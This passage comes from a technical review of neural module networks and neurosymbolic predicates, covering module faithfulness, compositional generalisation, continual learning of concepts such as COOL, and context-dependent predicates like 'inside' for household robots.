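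                           re-attend[above]( attend[circle] ) ) )
```

The two attend modules produce heatmaps over the image, one for red things and one for circles. Re-attend[above] shifts the circle heatmap upwards, combine[and] keeps the regions active in both the red heatmap and the shifted one, and measure[is] turns the result into a yes or no answer. Later versions call the attend module "find".

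The training questions about photographs needed 1,995 modules in 66,549 layouts, so modules were heavily reused. All the modules learned together from the answers alone. Andreas and colleagues expected the modules' specialisation to arise "naturally from the training objective". They also suggested that outside users could assemble the trained modules into their own queries, such as "a cat and not a dog".

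Such queries would work only if each module performed its own function whichever other modules it was combined with. Accurate answers are weak evidence of this, partly because the full system also includes a network that takes only the question as input. This network can predict that a bear is brown without using the image.

### How one module takes over another's work

In the layout count(filter[black](find[dogs])), find should select every dog and filter should keep the black ones. If find instead selects only the black dogs and filter passes everything through, the count is still right, so this is a reasoning shortcut.

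The question "how many dogs are there?" uses find[dogs] without a filter, but it may not expose the error, because find can behave differently in the two questions. Modern language encoders represent each word in its context, so the representation of "dogs" in "black dogs" can also encode "black". Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, show an example in which find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in a picture. They suspect that it was searching for eating llamas, because the sentence contained the word "eating". A neural predicate in DeepProbLog can't go wrong in this way, because it never receives the rule that uses it.

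Other modules can cause the same problem. A count module with access to the image features can count black dogs by itself, so find and filter receive little useful feedback. Leaving out a module also shifts its work to other modules. If no module picks the largest number, find[touchdown] has to select only the longest touchdown, instead of all of them, when a question asks about the longest one.

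### Checking each module's output

Subramanian and colleagues measured how far modules' behavior departs from what their names describe. In their first dataset, NLVR2, the task is to decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. The researchers supplied correct layouts, so parsing errors could not affect the result. Because the modules can choose only among boxes proposed by an object detector, the highest possible F1 score was 0.89.

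| Version | Answer accuracy | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count module uses image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module adds up box probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count module also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with words stripped of context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with find and filter pretrained on labels instead | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

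A developer who chose the version with the most accurate answers would get the least faithful modules. The most faithful version is 2.5 percentage points less accurate, and its modules still score only about half the maximum. Rare objects account for some of the remaining errors. That version's find module scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, so a module can work for one word and not for another.

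The pretraining labels came from a different dataset, with questions such as "Are there any red cars?". Concept supervision from one task therefore improved the modules in another, and pretraining by itself didn't reduce accuracy.

The second dataset, DROP, has questions about passages of text. Here *find* assigns probabilities to words, and unfaithfulness is measured by a loss that rises when a module gives little probability to the correct words. Adding automatically generated labels for the modules that find numbers and dates reduced this loss from 11.2 to 6.5, while the F1 score for answers went from 65.3 to 65.7. The general *find* module also improved, although these labels were not for its output. This is probably because selecting the wrong passage is less likely to lead to the right answer when the number module works correctly.

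Subramanian and colleagues tested whether more faithful modules generalise better to new arrangements. On NLVR2, they tested longer layouts, layouts with more filters, and layouts that combined two kinds of module never seen together in training. The least faithful version tended to generalise best. On DROP, they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than". Module labels raised the F1 score from 32.3 to 78.3.

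These results may differ because of which modules do most of the computation. On NLVR2, the least faithful version has a powerful count module that can compensate for whatever find and filter do. On DROP, the new operation needs the correct numbers as input, and a network that learned only to produce correct maximums may not supply them.

### New pairs in a fixed layout

In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested new combinations in a more controlled setting. Their dataset, SQOOP, pairs images of five scattered letters and digits with questions such as "Is A left of B?". Its 36 objects and four relations make 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each object on the left with only one object on the right. Training covers 144 questions, each with thousands of images, and the test covers the other 4,896.

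Every neural module network in the study had three modules, two for the object words and one for the relation. In the tree layout, each object module received the image directly, and the relation module combined their outputs. In the chain layout, the first object module passed its output to the second, which then passed its output to the relation module. The tree answered almost every new question correctly, while the chain was barely better than guessing. MAC and FiLM, two general-purpose networks without this three-module structure, had error rates of 14% and 35%.

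The chain could do the task, since it had little difficulty when all the questions appeared in training. A plausible explanation for its failure is that the first word always predicts the second in training. The second module in a chain receives the first one's output, so it can learn to depend on that particular module. In a tree, each object module receives only its own word and the image.

Bahdanau and colleagues also let the network learn which layout to use. On the hardest version, the result depended heavily on the initial probability of the tree:

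| Initial probability of the tree | Errors, separate weights for each word | Errors, mostly shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.9% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

They consider even 0.1 a generous starting point, since a realistic task has far more than two possible layouts.

In another experiment, the tree was fixed but each module learned which words to use. With one partner per object, the average error was 27%, and in most of the runs that generalised well, the object modules focused on different words. With two partners, nine of ten runs were almost perfect, including many in which the modules mixed the two object words. High accuracy on new pairs therefore didn't require a clean division of roles.

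SQOOP also tests only one kind of rearrangement. The words change places, but every question has the same structure, so the relation module always receives its input from two object modules.

### How finely to divide the work

Even with a correct tree, accuracy can fall if the training images are less varied. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) made a version of SQOOP in which each training image contains only the two objects in the question, and each object always appears with the same partner. Accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 84% with mostly shared weights, and from almost 100% to 88.5% with separate weights for each word. A module for A can probably learn to respond to B if the two always appear together.

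Their main question was how many tasks should share a module. They divided the system into three stages: an encoder that extracts features from the image, the modules in the layout, and a classifier that gives the answer. Each stage could have one network for all tasks, one for each group of tasks (such as all the colour questions) or one for each task. They then tested new combinations of colour, size, lighting and digit.

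Grouping tasks so that each group shared a module worked best, especially in the image encoder, which most earlier systems had shared across all tasks. A single network for all tasks did worst, with a gap of about 15 percentage points in some tests. Training on ten times as many images of the same combinations didn't improve accuracy, so the finest division didn't do worse than grouping simply because its modules had too few examples.

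The researchers then gave an existing system separate encoders for groups such as colours, shapes and counting. They tested it on CLEVR-CoGenT, where cubes and cylinders have different sets of colours in training and swap them in the test. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 77.3% on the new combinations but fell from 98.0% to 94.4% on familiar ones.

The original system answered 40% of questions about shape correctly, which suggests that it distinguished cubes from cylinders largely by colour. A module that relied purely on colour would misname both in the test and get only the spheres right, about a third of the answers if the three shapes are equally common. Separate encoders raised the score to 52%, so most of the problem probably remained. On questions about whether two objects have the same shape, they lowered the score from 89% to 79%.

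D'Amario and colleagues supplied the correct layouts and measured only answers. They leave open why grouping helps. A pilot experiment suggested that their design could do worse when the training layouts are biased.

### When modules specialise in theory

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting simple enough to solve exactly. Each of eight objects is described by its size, shape and colour, with two options for each, and has a position number that no other object shares. A network must predict outputs that depend on the description, such as which way to turn, and another output unique to each object.

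The network can predict the turn by using the description or by memorising the position numbers. Both methods fit the training data, but three suitable examples are enough to learn to use the description, while memorising requires all eight. Four random examples are enough to learn to use the description 91% of the time.

Jarvis and colleagues analysed linear networks, which only multiply and add, trained by gradient descent from small random weights. These networks learn patterns of correlation between inputs and outputs. Since each object's description and position always occur together, the two become part of the same pattern, and the network uses both. From the paper's formulas, we can work out how much of the turn comes from the description:

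$$\text{share} = \frac{2^n}{2^n + k r^2}$$

Here n is the number of descriptive features, k is the number of copies of the position signal, and r is the signal's strength. With three features and one copy of the signal at strength 1, the share is 8/9. The network would still choose correctly if the object moved to the position of one that required the opposite turn. If kr² rose to 8, the share would be one half, and the two influences would cancel out.

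By the paper's definition, a module has specialised only if the share from the position is zero. A single network doesn't meet this standard on any dataset in the family, and neither do separate modules for the two kinds of output if both receive the position. Only complete separation of inputs and outputs meets it. The standard is strict, since a network with a share of 8/9 would pass many practical tests. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) gives some experimental support, reporting that only extreme separation between modules made them specialise in a simple task.

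Jarvis and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network on images of three handwritten digits. The network had to name each digit and classify the whole number as one of 1,000 classes. Its digit predictions generalised well when the two tasks had separate layers and less well when they shared layers. Each set of separate layers still received the whole image, so the experiment supports separating the outputs but doesn't test the stricter claim about inputs.

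A developer can rarely separate inputs completely in photographs. In the paper's example, a module for "red" trained on many images of Ferraris may learn to rely on the logo or other features of cars, and then fail to find a red ball.

### What later systems changed

Few current systems use the 2015 design. According to *Visual question answering* (2025), versions from 2017 replaced the grammar parser with layouts learned by reinforcement learning. In 2023, VisProg and ViperGPT had a large language model write a short program that calls ready-made vision modules. These modules aren't trained together on the answers, so training can't shift one module's work to another.

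The program can still give a right answer for the wrong reason. According to *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a call can run correctly without supplying any visual evidence relevant to the question. *CodeV* (2025) describes a way to check systems that search an image by cropping it. Another model judges whether any crop contains the object in question, and the score is the share of correct answers with at least one such crop.

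LEFT also uses a language model to write programs, but it went back to trainable predicates and took their names from the question. It trains a separate network for each predicate, so it has no suitable network for a word it has never seen. *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2025) instead uses one network for all predicates. This network receives an object's features and a word embedding of the predicate's name, which is a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways.

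NeSyCoCo's second change is to put every score between 0 and 1 and multiply the scores, so each predicate affects the result. LEFT's scores have no fixed range, and it combines them by taking the minimum. If matching objects score about 5 for "red" and about 50 for "rubber", the minimum for red rubber objects depends only on "red". Putting the scores on a common scale doesn't make them calibrated probabilities.

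On ReaSCAN, a test of locating objects from unfamiliar combinations of descriptions, NeSyCoCo reached 97.5% accuracy and LEFT 92.3%. The new scoring and the operations that go with it added 4 points, and the embeddings added 1. On CLEVR-CoGenT, NeSyCoCo scored 99.6% on familiar combinations but only 78.8% on new ones, where LEFT scored 76.2%. Better composition therefore did little to correct predicates that confuse colour with shape.

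Kamali and colleagues also replaced words in the programs with synonyms that were not in the training data. With every listed word replaced, accuracy was 73.4%, against 49.5% for LEFT. They then compared each synonym's scores with those of the original word, which is a more direct test of meaning:

| Original and synonym | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|
| large, huge | 0.97 |
| metal, metallic | 0.69 |
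| brown, chocolate | 0.20 |
| cube, box | 0.06 |
| sphere, ball | −0.02 |

Accuracy on questions with one word replaced also depended on the source of the embeddings. It ranged from 80.7% to 92.1% across three sources, although all three gave 99.7% on the original questions.

### What accuracy in a new arrangement shows

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) still treats it as a hypothesis that reusable components help with unfamiliar combinations. This is hard to test, partly because a new arrangement may not pose a new problem. For example, extracting the vowels from a word and then sorting them gives the same result as sorting the word's letters and then extracting the vowels.

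In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters, then tested them on new sequences of the same functions. Each transformer performs all the functions without a separate module for each, so the results apply to neural module networks only by analogy.

Models that learned only from final outputs scored 70% on sequences of six functions when every test sequence was equivalent to one from training, but 4% when none was. In another test, the functions were random substitution tables, which almost never produce equivalent sequences. Models that learned only from final outputs scored zero, while those that also learned from every intermediate output were almost perfect. Intermediate outputs play a similar role here to module labels on DROP.

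Even the models with intermediate outputs did worse when functions appeared in positions that were rare in training. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) argues that in language models, too, a new task can connect familiar modules in ways that training never covered. In its experiments, practising missing skills separately was not enough to restore performance on deeper combinations. Restoring it required training examples that combined the skills.

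High accuracy can also hide errors that cancel out in both old and new arrangements. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), a network generalised to new combinations of inputs even though its modules matched the intended functions only up to a scaling and an added constant. Such constants can cancel in a sum, as they did for the pair of digit networks that read one too high and one too low. The error appears only when a new arrangement uses one module without the other.

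High accuracy on new arrangements therefore shows that modules kept their roles only if a change of role would have led to wrong answers. Of the design choices, labels for module outputs have the best evidence, because they improved the outputs themselves on both NLVR2 and DROP. Direct evidence from NLVR2 also supports limiting what each module receives, by withholding image features from the count module and sentence context from the find module. The evidence for tree layouts, grouped encoders and normalised scores comes mainly from the accuracy of answers, so these choices may make a system more accurate without making its modules safe to reuse separately.

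## What happens when a shared predicate goes on learning?

Suppose the kitchen robot's `inside` predicate is applied to a washing machine for the first time and misses some of the socks. The developer can freeze the predicate and accept the errors, train it further, train a copy, or build a new predicate for washing machine drums. Each choice has a different effect on `cups_stored`, which relies on the original predicate.

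### Four ways to meet a new task

| Choice | Earlier tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the predicate | Nothing changes, as long as its inputs stay the same | Its errors remain |
| Update it | Its outputs may get better or worse | It learns from the new examples |
| Copy it and adapt the copy | Nothing changes | It starts from the old knowledge, but later corrections may need making twice |
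| Add a new predicate | Nothing changes | It needs its own training data, and the vocabulary grows |

A frozen predicate's output can still change if the network that supplies its input goes on learning. Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026) encountered this with simulated robot arms in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*. Their modular system uses small networks called experts to predict how a scene will change. For each new task, it freezes the old experts and adds three new ones. But the network that processes the camera images went on learning, so the frozen experts' inputs drifted. To measure what the modular design contributed, the researchers had to freeze the image network too. They report that modularity balanced reuse and forgetting better than conventional methods, but that no method fully solved the problem.

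Updating is safer in a modular system because, as Mendez and Eaton point out, only the components that the new task uses have to change. This protects `open` while the developer retrains `inside`, but not `cups_stored`, which uses `inside`.

*MoRe* (2026) applies a compromise between freezing and copying to data that arrive in sequence. The method first runs its old modules on the new data without training and scores how well each one still fits. It keeps these modules frozen but passes their outputs through a small trainable map that starts as the identity. It adds new modules for whatever the old ones leave unexplained. The fit score depends on statistical patterns over time, so a good score is no evidence that a module matches a human-named concept.

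Adding a predicate can take very little data. Mao and colleagues describe a system that learns a new visual concept from one or a few examples, helped by sentences such as "X is a kind of Y". It is harder to tell whether the new predicate duplicates an old one. A program can check this when predicates have written definitions. *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a register of its definitions and reuses an equivalent one if it exists. The system also deletes rules that make false predictions. Neural predicates have no written definitions to compare, and the researchers leave them to future work.

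### How a second task can undo correct colours

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, began the study of what happens to concepts when tasks with written rules arrive one after another. In their simplified example, a network names the colour of one object at a time, and a rule compares the names to decide whether two objects have the same colour. The first task contains only gray and red objects, which the network learns to name correctly, and the second contains only green and blue ones.

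To solve the second task, the network only has to give green and blue different names. It can call green "gray" and blue "red":

| Objects | Names from the network | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gray and red (first task) | gray, red | different | yes |
| green and blue (second task) | gray, red | different | yes |
| gray and green (a later task) | gray, gray | same | no |

The network now merges four colours into two concepts, yet it still scores perfectly on both tasks. If it has ten colour names available, 90 ways of naming green and blue fit the second task. In 34 of them, at least one new colour gets the name of an old one.

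The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training data. A stored example normally consists of an image and its answer. Replaying an image of gray and red with the answer "different" checks only that the two colours still have different names, so the network could even swap the names. Replay never compares gray with green, because no stored image contains both. Dark Experience Replay (DER), a stronger version, stores the old network's scores for the possible answers, but these scores also cover only "same" and "different".

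Training on all the colours at once could prevent the collapse if it included enough pairs. Ten colours form 45 pairs, and each pair included in training rules out merging those two colours. Five tasks with two colours each cover only five of those pairs. *LTLZinc* (2025), a benchmark for continual learning with logical rules, also reports that the choice of training examples matters as much as the rule, and that a simple change in sampling can make shortcuts far more likely.

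### Rehearsing the concepts

COOL, the method that Marconato and colleagues propose, stores the old network's concept probabilities with each old image. While the network trains on a new task, an extra loss compares its present output for the stored images with the earlier one:

$$\alpha \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(c \mid x) \,\|\, q_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)\big) \; - \; \beta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

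The first term measures how far the concept probabilities have moved from the stored ones, and the second is ordinary replay of the answer y. The weights α and β set their relative importance. If the old network gave "gray" a probability of 0.95 for some image, the new one now has to stay close to that, so swapping gray and red increases the loss.

Rehearsal doesn't stop the network from classifying green as gray, because the stored images from the first task contain no green. COOL therefore also uses concept labels on a few images in each task. The labels train the network to classify green and blue correctly during the second task, and rehearsal preserves those classifications during the third.

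The researchers justify rehearsal with a bound on the average loss over all t tasks so far:

$$\text{average loss} \le \frac{1}{t} L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{t-1}{t}\Big[ L_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) + \gamma \sum_{x} \lVert p_\theta(c \mid x) - p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(c \mid x) \rVert_1 \Big]$$

The loss stays low if the updated network does well on the new task, the previous network did well on the old tasks, and the concept probabilities have changed little between the two networks. This holds for any task rules.

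However, the bound depends on the answers and not on the true concepts, so a network that had the colours wrong from the start but answered correctly would satisfy it just as well. The constant γ also grows as the lowest probability that either network gives to a correct answer shrinks. If one correct answer gets a probability of 0.001, γ contains a factor of 1,000, and the bound may be too loose to be useful. Finally, the sum covers all the training images, whereas COOL can rehearse only the few hundred or thousand it has stored.

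### Results on the three benchmarks

The first benchmark splits the addition of handwritten digits into nine tasks, from pairs that sum to 0 or 1 up to pairs that sum to 16 or 17. It has no shortcuts, so the only danger is that the model forgets small digits once they stop appearing. The second benchmark has a first task made up of 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8, and a second task that covers all sums of two odd digits. The third is the full version of the colour example, with five tasks that each introduce two colours and two shapes.

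The table gives percentages after the last task, averaged over all tasks. "New combinations" are pairs of familiar digits or objects that never appeared together in training, such as an odd digit with an even one. All networks use DeepProbLog.

| Benchmark and concept labels | Training | Answers | Concepts | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine addition tasks, no labels | No protection | 6.9 | 6.7 | |
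| | DER | 68.3 | 81.3 | |
| | COOL | 71.9 | 84.5 | |
| Even, then odd digits, 10% labelled | No protection | 59.9 | 49.4 | 12.3 |
| | DER | 77.5 | 49.5 | 6.8 |
| | COOL | 70.7 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| Colours and shapes, 10% labelled | No protection | 39.9 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
| | DER | 75.1 | 19.2 | 26.1 |
| | COOL | 85.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 |

DER's concept scores on the last two benchmarks are close to one half and one fifth. A network would get these scores if it named everything in the most recent task correctly and everything from earlier tasks wrongly. The network learned each task's concepts from concept labels, then lost them when it trained on the next task, although the replayed answers stayed mostly right.

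Networks trained with answer replay often ended up misreading the digits in a way that still gave correct sums in the first task. They read 0, 2 and 4 as 5, 7 and 9, and 6 and 8 as 1 and 3. Each of the task's four sums adds one digit from the first group to one from the second, so the errors of +5 and −5 cancel. DER even beat COOL on answers here, by 77.5% to 70.7%, despite learning worse concepts.

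COOL needs its labels when shortcuts exist. Without any, it classified 8.5% of the colours and shapes correctly, which is no better than guessing among ten options. With labels on 1% of the images, about 12 per task, it reached 85.9%. Storing the concept probabilities adds almost no memory or training time beyond what DER already requires.

The score of 91.9% on new combinations of objects should be interpreted with some care, because the right answer for all of these pairs is "different". The test detects networks that merge colours or shapes, but a network that consistently swapped red and green would pass it.

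On the nine addition tasks, COOL reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. Accuracy on a task fell by an average of 29 percentage points between learning it and the end of the sequence, compared with 31 for DER and 63 with no protection against forgetting. COOL and DER differed more in forward transfer. Before training on each next task, COOL's network was 83 points more accurate than an untrained one, compared with 45 points for DER's. COOL's figure is surprisingly high, because four of the eight next tasks introduce digits that the network has never seen. If it failed on every pair with an unfamiliar digit, and all pairs were equally common, its accuracy could average only about 74%, which is too low for an 83-point gain.

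The same benchmark also shows the advantage of a written rule, which further training can't change. Marconato and colleagues tested a network that had to learn addition as well as the digits, and gave it digit labels for 10% of the data. With COOL, it classified 78% of the digits correctly, which should give about 61% correct sums if errors are independent. Only 38% of its sums were correct, so it had apparently forgotten part of the addition too.

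### A shared base of unnamed predicates

People had named the concepts in COOL's experiments, so someone could check them, but the predicates shared in *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) have no names. The system starts from given facts rather than images, such as which nodes of a graph are connected and which are red. It learns four target predicates in turn, from "next to a red node" to "exactly two steps from several red nodes". A shared base of network layers computes intermediate predicates, and a separate module for each task combines them. Each new task continues to train the shared base.

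The inherited base gave clear forward transfer. Compared with training from scratch, the loss fell slightly faster on arithmetic tasks and much faster on trees and graphs. In a reinforcement learning test with six stackable blocks, the base made no difference on the first three goals. It made learning much faster on the two harder goals, where some networks trained from scratch never found the best policy.

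As the base changed, the loss on earlier tasks rose because their modules had learned to combine the old intermediate predicates. Replaying data from all the earlier tasks kept that loss low. One result suggested backward transfer. On trees, the loss for "is the root" had levelled off, then fell to zero once training on the next task began. In runs with replay, the extra training on the first task could also explain the drop.

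He and colleagues tested only the target predicates and the block-stacking policies, not what the shared predicates mean, and their type of network doesn't produce rules that people can read. The colour example shows that replay can preserve every answer while the intermediate predicates change, so nobody could safely use one of these predicates in a new rule.

### Freezing a relational module

In an older experiment, Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2020) froze the shared part instead. Their PrediNet, introduced in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, selects 32 pairs of objects in an image and computes 16 numerical relations for each pair. They trained it on one set of tasks, froze it together with the layers that process the image, and then trained only a new output network on the new tasks.

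The images showed coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid. The researchers compared PrediNet with four replacement modules: two ordinary networks, a relation network and an attention module.

| First task | New task | PrediNet | Other modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the outer two of three objects in a line match? | Recognise three column patterns | 90% | All lower |
| Recognise five column patterns | Recognise five row patterns | 85% | All at chance |
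| Recognise three row patterns | Do two rows have the same pattern? | Better than two of the four | Two did as well or better |

When the first task in the last row used columns instead, PrediNet did about as well as before, and all four alternatives fell to chance. This is good evidence that PrediNet's frozen relations captured something about matching objects that didn't depend on the direction in which they were arranged.

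It is weaker evidence about meaning, because the new output network could learn from labelled examples how to use each relation. Shanahan and colleagues say they have no intuitive understanding of the relations PrediNet learned. A person who writes `washer_emptied` by hand has no such output network, so they need to know in advance what `inside` detects.

### Modular systems since 2025

Newer systems also try to select the right component automatically. Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation*, use one system to infer which stage of a task is under way, such as watching a stimulus or responding to it. A second system, a recurrent network, has a component for each stage, so tasks that share a stage also share its component. It learned six neuroscience tasks one after another without catastrophic forgetting, and it forgot less than did two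 established methods that use a single network. Learning also transferred forwards to later tasks and backwards to earlier ones.

The first system merged waiting at the start with remembering a stimulus, which its designers had defined as separate stages, because the two stages had indistinguishable inputs and target responses in the training data. This made no difference to the six tasks, but the system would need to split the stages for a later task that treated them differently.

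Whether reuse helps depends on how related the tasks are. In *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), connections to earlier knowledge helped a network learn several versions of one chaotic system, but gave no clear advantage when the systems were dissimilar. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) reports that modular and single networks behave similarly when their internal representations have many dimensions. Neither result concerns named predicates, but both suggest that dividing a network into modules is not enough to make reuse work.

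### Choosing between freezing and updating

Freezing is better when tests of the predicate's own output show that it is right, but it keeps any error those tests missed, such as a failure to detect dark socks. Updating can repair such an error. In the earlier experiments with digits, training on sums and products at the same time corrected concepts that training on sums alone had left wrong. But when tasks arrive in sequence and the developer protects only the old answers, COOL's experiments show that updating can ruin concepts that were right.

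Concept rehearsal partly shares freezing's weakness, because it treats the old network's outputs as correct. If the stored output for a dark sock is wrongly "not inside", the extra loss penalises the network for learning the right answer. A developer who knows about the error could replace the stored output with a human label or remove the image from the stored set. They would then need concept labels for old tasks as well as new ones, at least where the predicate is likely to be wrong.

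None of these experiments compares all four choices on the same named predicate. Until one does, copying the predicate is a cautious way to try to repair it. The developer can train the copy on the washing machine, also test it on labelled images from the kitchen, and replace the original only if the copy still applies `inside` correctly to the cups.

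## Can one definition of a predicate serve every context?

English uses the word "in" for several different relations. A flower is in a vase even though most of it sticks out of the top, and a crack is in a vase even though it is not in the space the vase encloses. A pen lying halfway out of a drawer is in the drawer for someone looking for it, but not for someone who wants to close the drawer. A developer who trains a single network called `inside` has to choose the test it applies or let it learn one from the training labels.

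The table compares three possible tests with ordinary usage. The last column is a check on tests that accept too much.

| Test | Flower in a vase | Crack in a vase | Pen half out of a drawer | Sticker on the outside of a vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the object is in the enclosed space | no | no | no | no |
| Some of the object is in the enclosed space | yes | no | yes | no |
| The object moves when the container moves | yes | yes | yes | yes |
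| Ordinary usage | yes | yes | depends | no |

None of the tests matches usage. Only the test based on movement accepts the crack, but it also accepts the sticker.

A household robot will have to judge whether a pen sticking out of a drawer is inside it. Suppose half the people who label the training images are thinking about finding things and half about closing drawers. The first group will label such images "inside" and the second "not inside", and a network trained on both sets of labels will output about 0.5. More images labeled this way won't change the result, because the two groups mean different things by "inside".

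### One classifier, or one for each pair of objects

A developer could train a separate classifier for each pair of object and container, such as flower and vase or sock and washing machine. Twenty kinds of object and five kinds of container would require 100 classifiers. If the training images cover 60 of the pairs, the other 40 have no classifier, and each of the 60 learns from only a small part of the data.

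A shared classifier learns from all the images and gives an output for every pair, including the 40 new ones. But it tends to learn whichever test fits most of its labels. If most labels come from socks in drums and cups in cupboards, where the container surrounds the whole object, the classifier may well reject the flower.

Robot planners often use a design between these two, dividing predicates by type of object. For example, `inside(garment, drum)` and `inside(flower, vase)` might be separate predicates, so that shirts and socks share a test but flowers don't. A person must then decide in advance which objects belong together. The nearest experimental support comes from D'Amario and colleagues, whose networks handled new combinations best when groups of related tasks shared a module. Their tasks involved colours, sizes and digits, so the result is only suggestive for spatial relations.

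### Places that look alike

A predicate such as "left of" can also be ambiguous because it depends on the frame of reference. One way to remove this ambiguity is to define every symbol from the robot's own point of view. In *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning*, James, Rosman and Konidaris (2019) call such symbols portable because the robot takes its sensors with it to every new task.

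The researchers' introductory example is a robot that moves around the corridors of a building and senses only the walls and windows near it. From this data it learns three symbols, which they named window-junction, wall-junction and dead-end. A symbol defined by map coordinates would become useless if the building were somewhere else on the map, but these symbols would still apply because a dead end would look the same to the robot.

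The robot also learns what its skills do. One skill, Inward, takes it from a dead end towards the centre of the building. In terms of the portable symbols, Inward leads to a window-junction half the time and a wall-junction the other half. Any given corridor always leads to the same junction, but the dead ends look the same, so the learned rule groups them together. The one-half figure also depends on the building's layout, and would probably be different in a building with more windows. So the definition of `dead-end` can be correct in every building even if a rule that predicts what follows a dead end is correct in only one.

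James and colleagues solve this by adding a number to each symbol, as in `dead-end(3)`. The robot groups its starting positions by where each skill takes it, measured in the current task's coordinates, and gives each group an arbitrary number. It then tries its skills and counts how often each number follows another. For example, it may learn that going anticlockwise from a place numbered 5 leads to a place numbered 2. James and colleagues prove that the portable symbols and these numbers, together with a description of the goal in the task's own coordinates, are enough to calculate the probability that the robot can carry out any given plan.

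The numbers come from the robot's own movements, so nobody has to label anything by hand, but the robot has to learn them again in every new task. James and colleagues measured the cost in two simulated domains, counting how many times the robot had to execute a skill before its model was accurate enough:

| Domain | First task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A rod that slides and turns between blocks | about 600 | about 330 after two tasks |
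| A treasure hunt with ladders, doors and keys | about 1,600 | about 900 after four levels, 700 after seven |

Reuse therefore roughly halved the experience the robot needed, and much of what remained went into learning the numbers. The robot chose its skills at random, so it took a long time to reach every relevant place. A robot that explored deliberately would probably need less experience. The accuracy test used plans of only two steps, so it doesn't show how the model would do on long ones.

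A kitchen robot would face the same problem with a row of identical cupboard doors. The robot could reuse its symbol for a closed door from the last kitchen, but it would have to find out which door has the cups behind it.

### Putting the context in the rule

A developer can define a relation narrowly and handle context in the rules that use it. In the robot-safety rules of Ye and colleagues, "above" means the same thing whether a cup or a towel is over a laptop. Only the cup is unsafe, because the rule also includes the condition that the object is hard.

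The same approach works for the pen if two narrower predicates replace `inside`:

```
pen_found         if   partly_within(pen, drawer)
drawer_can_close  if   for every object x:  not sticks_out(x, drawer)
```

When a pen is halfway out of the drawer, `partly_within` and `sticks_out` are now both true, and the labels don't conflict. People are also likely to agree more often about whether any part of a pen sticks out than about whether the pen is "inside".

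Whoever writes the rules now has to handle what used to be a labelling problem. They have to foresee that a towel may be soaking wet, then add a predicate for wetness and someone or something to judge it. If they don't, the robot holds the wet towel over the laptop even though every atom in the rule has the correct value. Testing the predicates can't reveal this mistake, but a person reading the rule might notice it.

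Narrow relations also help only if the uses share something that a network can judge. A flower in a vase and a pen in a drawer are both partly within an enclosed space, but a crack in a vase is not, so it needs its own predicate.

### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models have learned from many sentences about vases, drawers and cracks, so they might be able to choose the right sense of a word based on the objects in the question. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built a robot planner, Pix2Pred, on this idea in *From Pixels to Predicates*. It needs no training labels for its visual predicates. To evaluate an atom, it sends the model the camera images and the predicate's name, with a short description of each object filled in.

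The model also proposes the predicates. From a few human demonstrations, it lists every atom that might matter, along with synonyms and antonyms, which gave more than 100 predicates in most of the test domains. Pix2Pred then searches for a small set that lets a planner reproduce the demonstrations efficiently. If the model evaluates "touching" more consistently than "next to", the search can select "touching". The search therefore avoids some predicates that the model evaluates badly, but only if the errors show up in the demonstrations.

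Athalye and colleagues tested Pix2Pred on images from a real four-legged robot, with new objects, new rooms and new goals. They counted a test as a success if the system produced a correct plan. After six demonstrations of clearing and wiping a table, it succeeded in all 15 tests. After ten demonstrations of operating a juicer, it succeeded in 10 of 15. A vision-language model that was given the demonstrations and planned directly, without predicates, succeeded in 11 of the table tests and 5 of the juicer tests. The researchers found that every Pix2Pred failure on the real images came from a wrong judgement about a predicate during the test.

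The way Pix2Pred prompts its model could cause some errors. After the first step, the prompt includes the previous images, the previous judgements and the action the robot has just taken. This context can help when the new image is unclear, but it can also lead the model to repeat an earlier mistake. The researchers noticed this and added a second prompt, in which they ask the model to check how it used the previous judgements. They used this prompt only during training, to make the labels as accurate as possible.

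The model may also answer "unknown", which Pix2Pred treats as false, so `washer_emptied` would count a sock as gone whenever the model couldn't tell.

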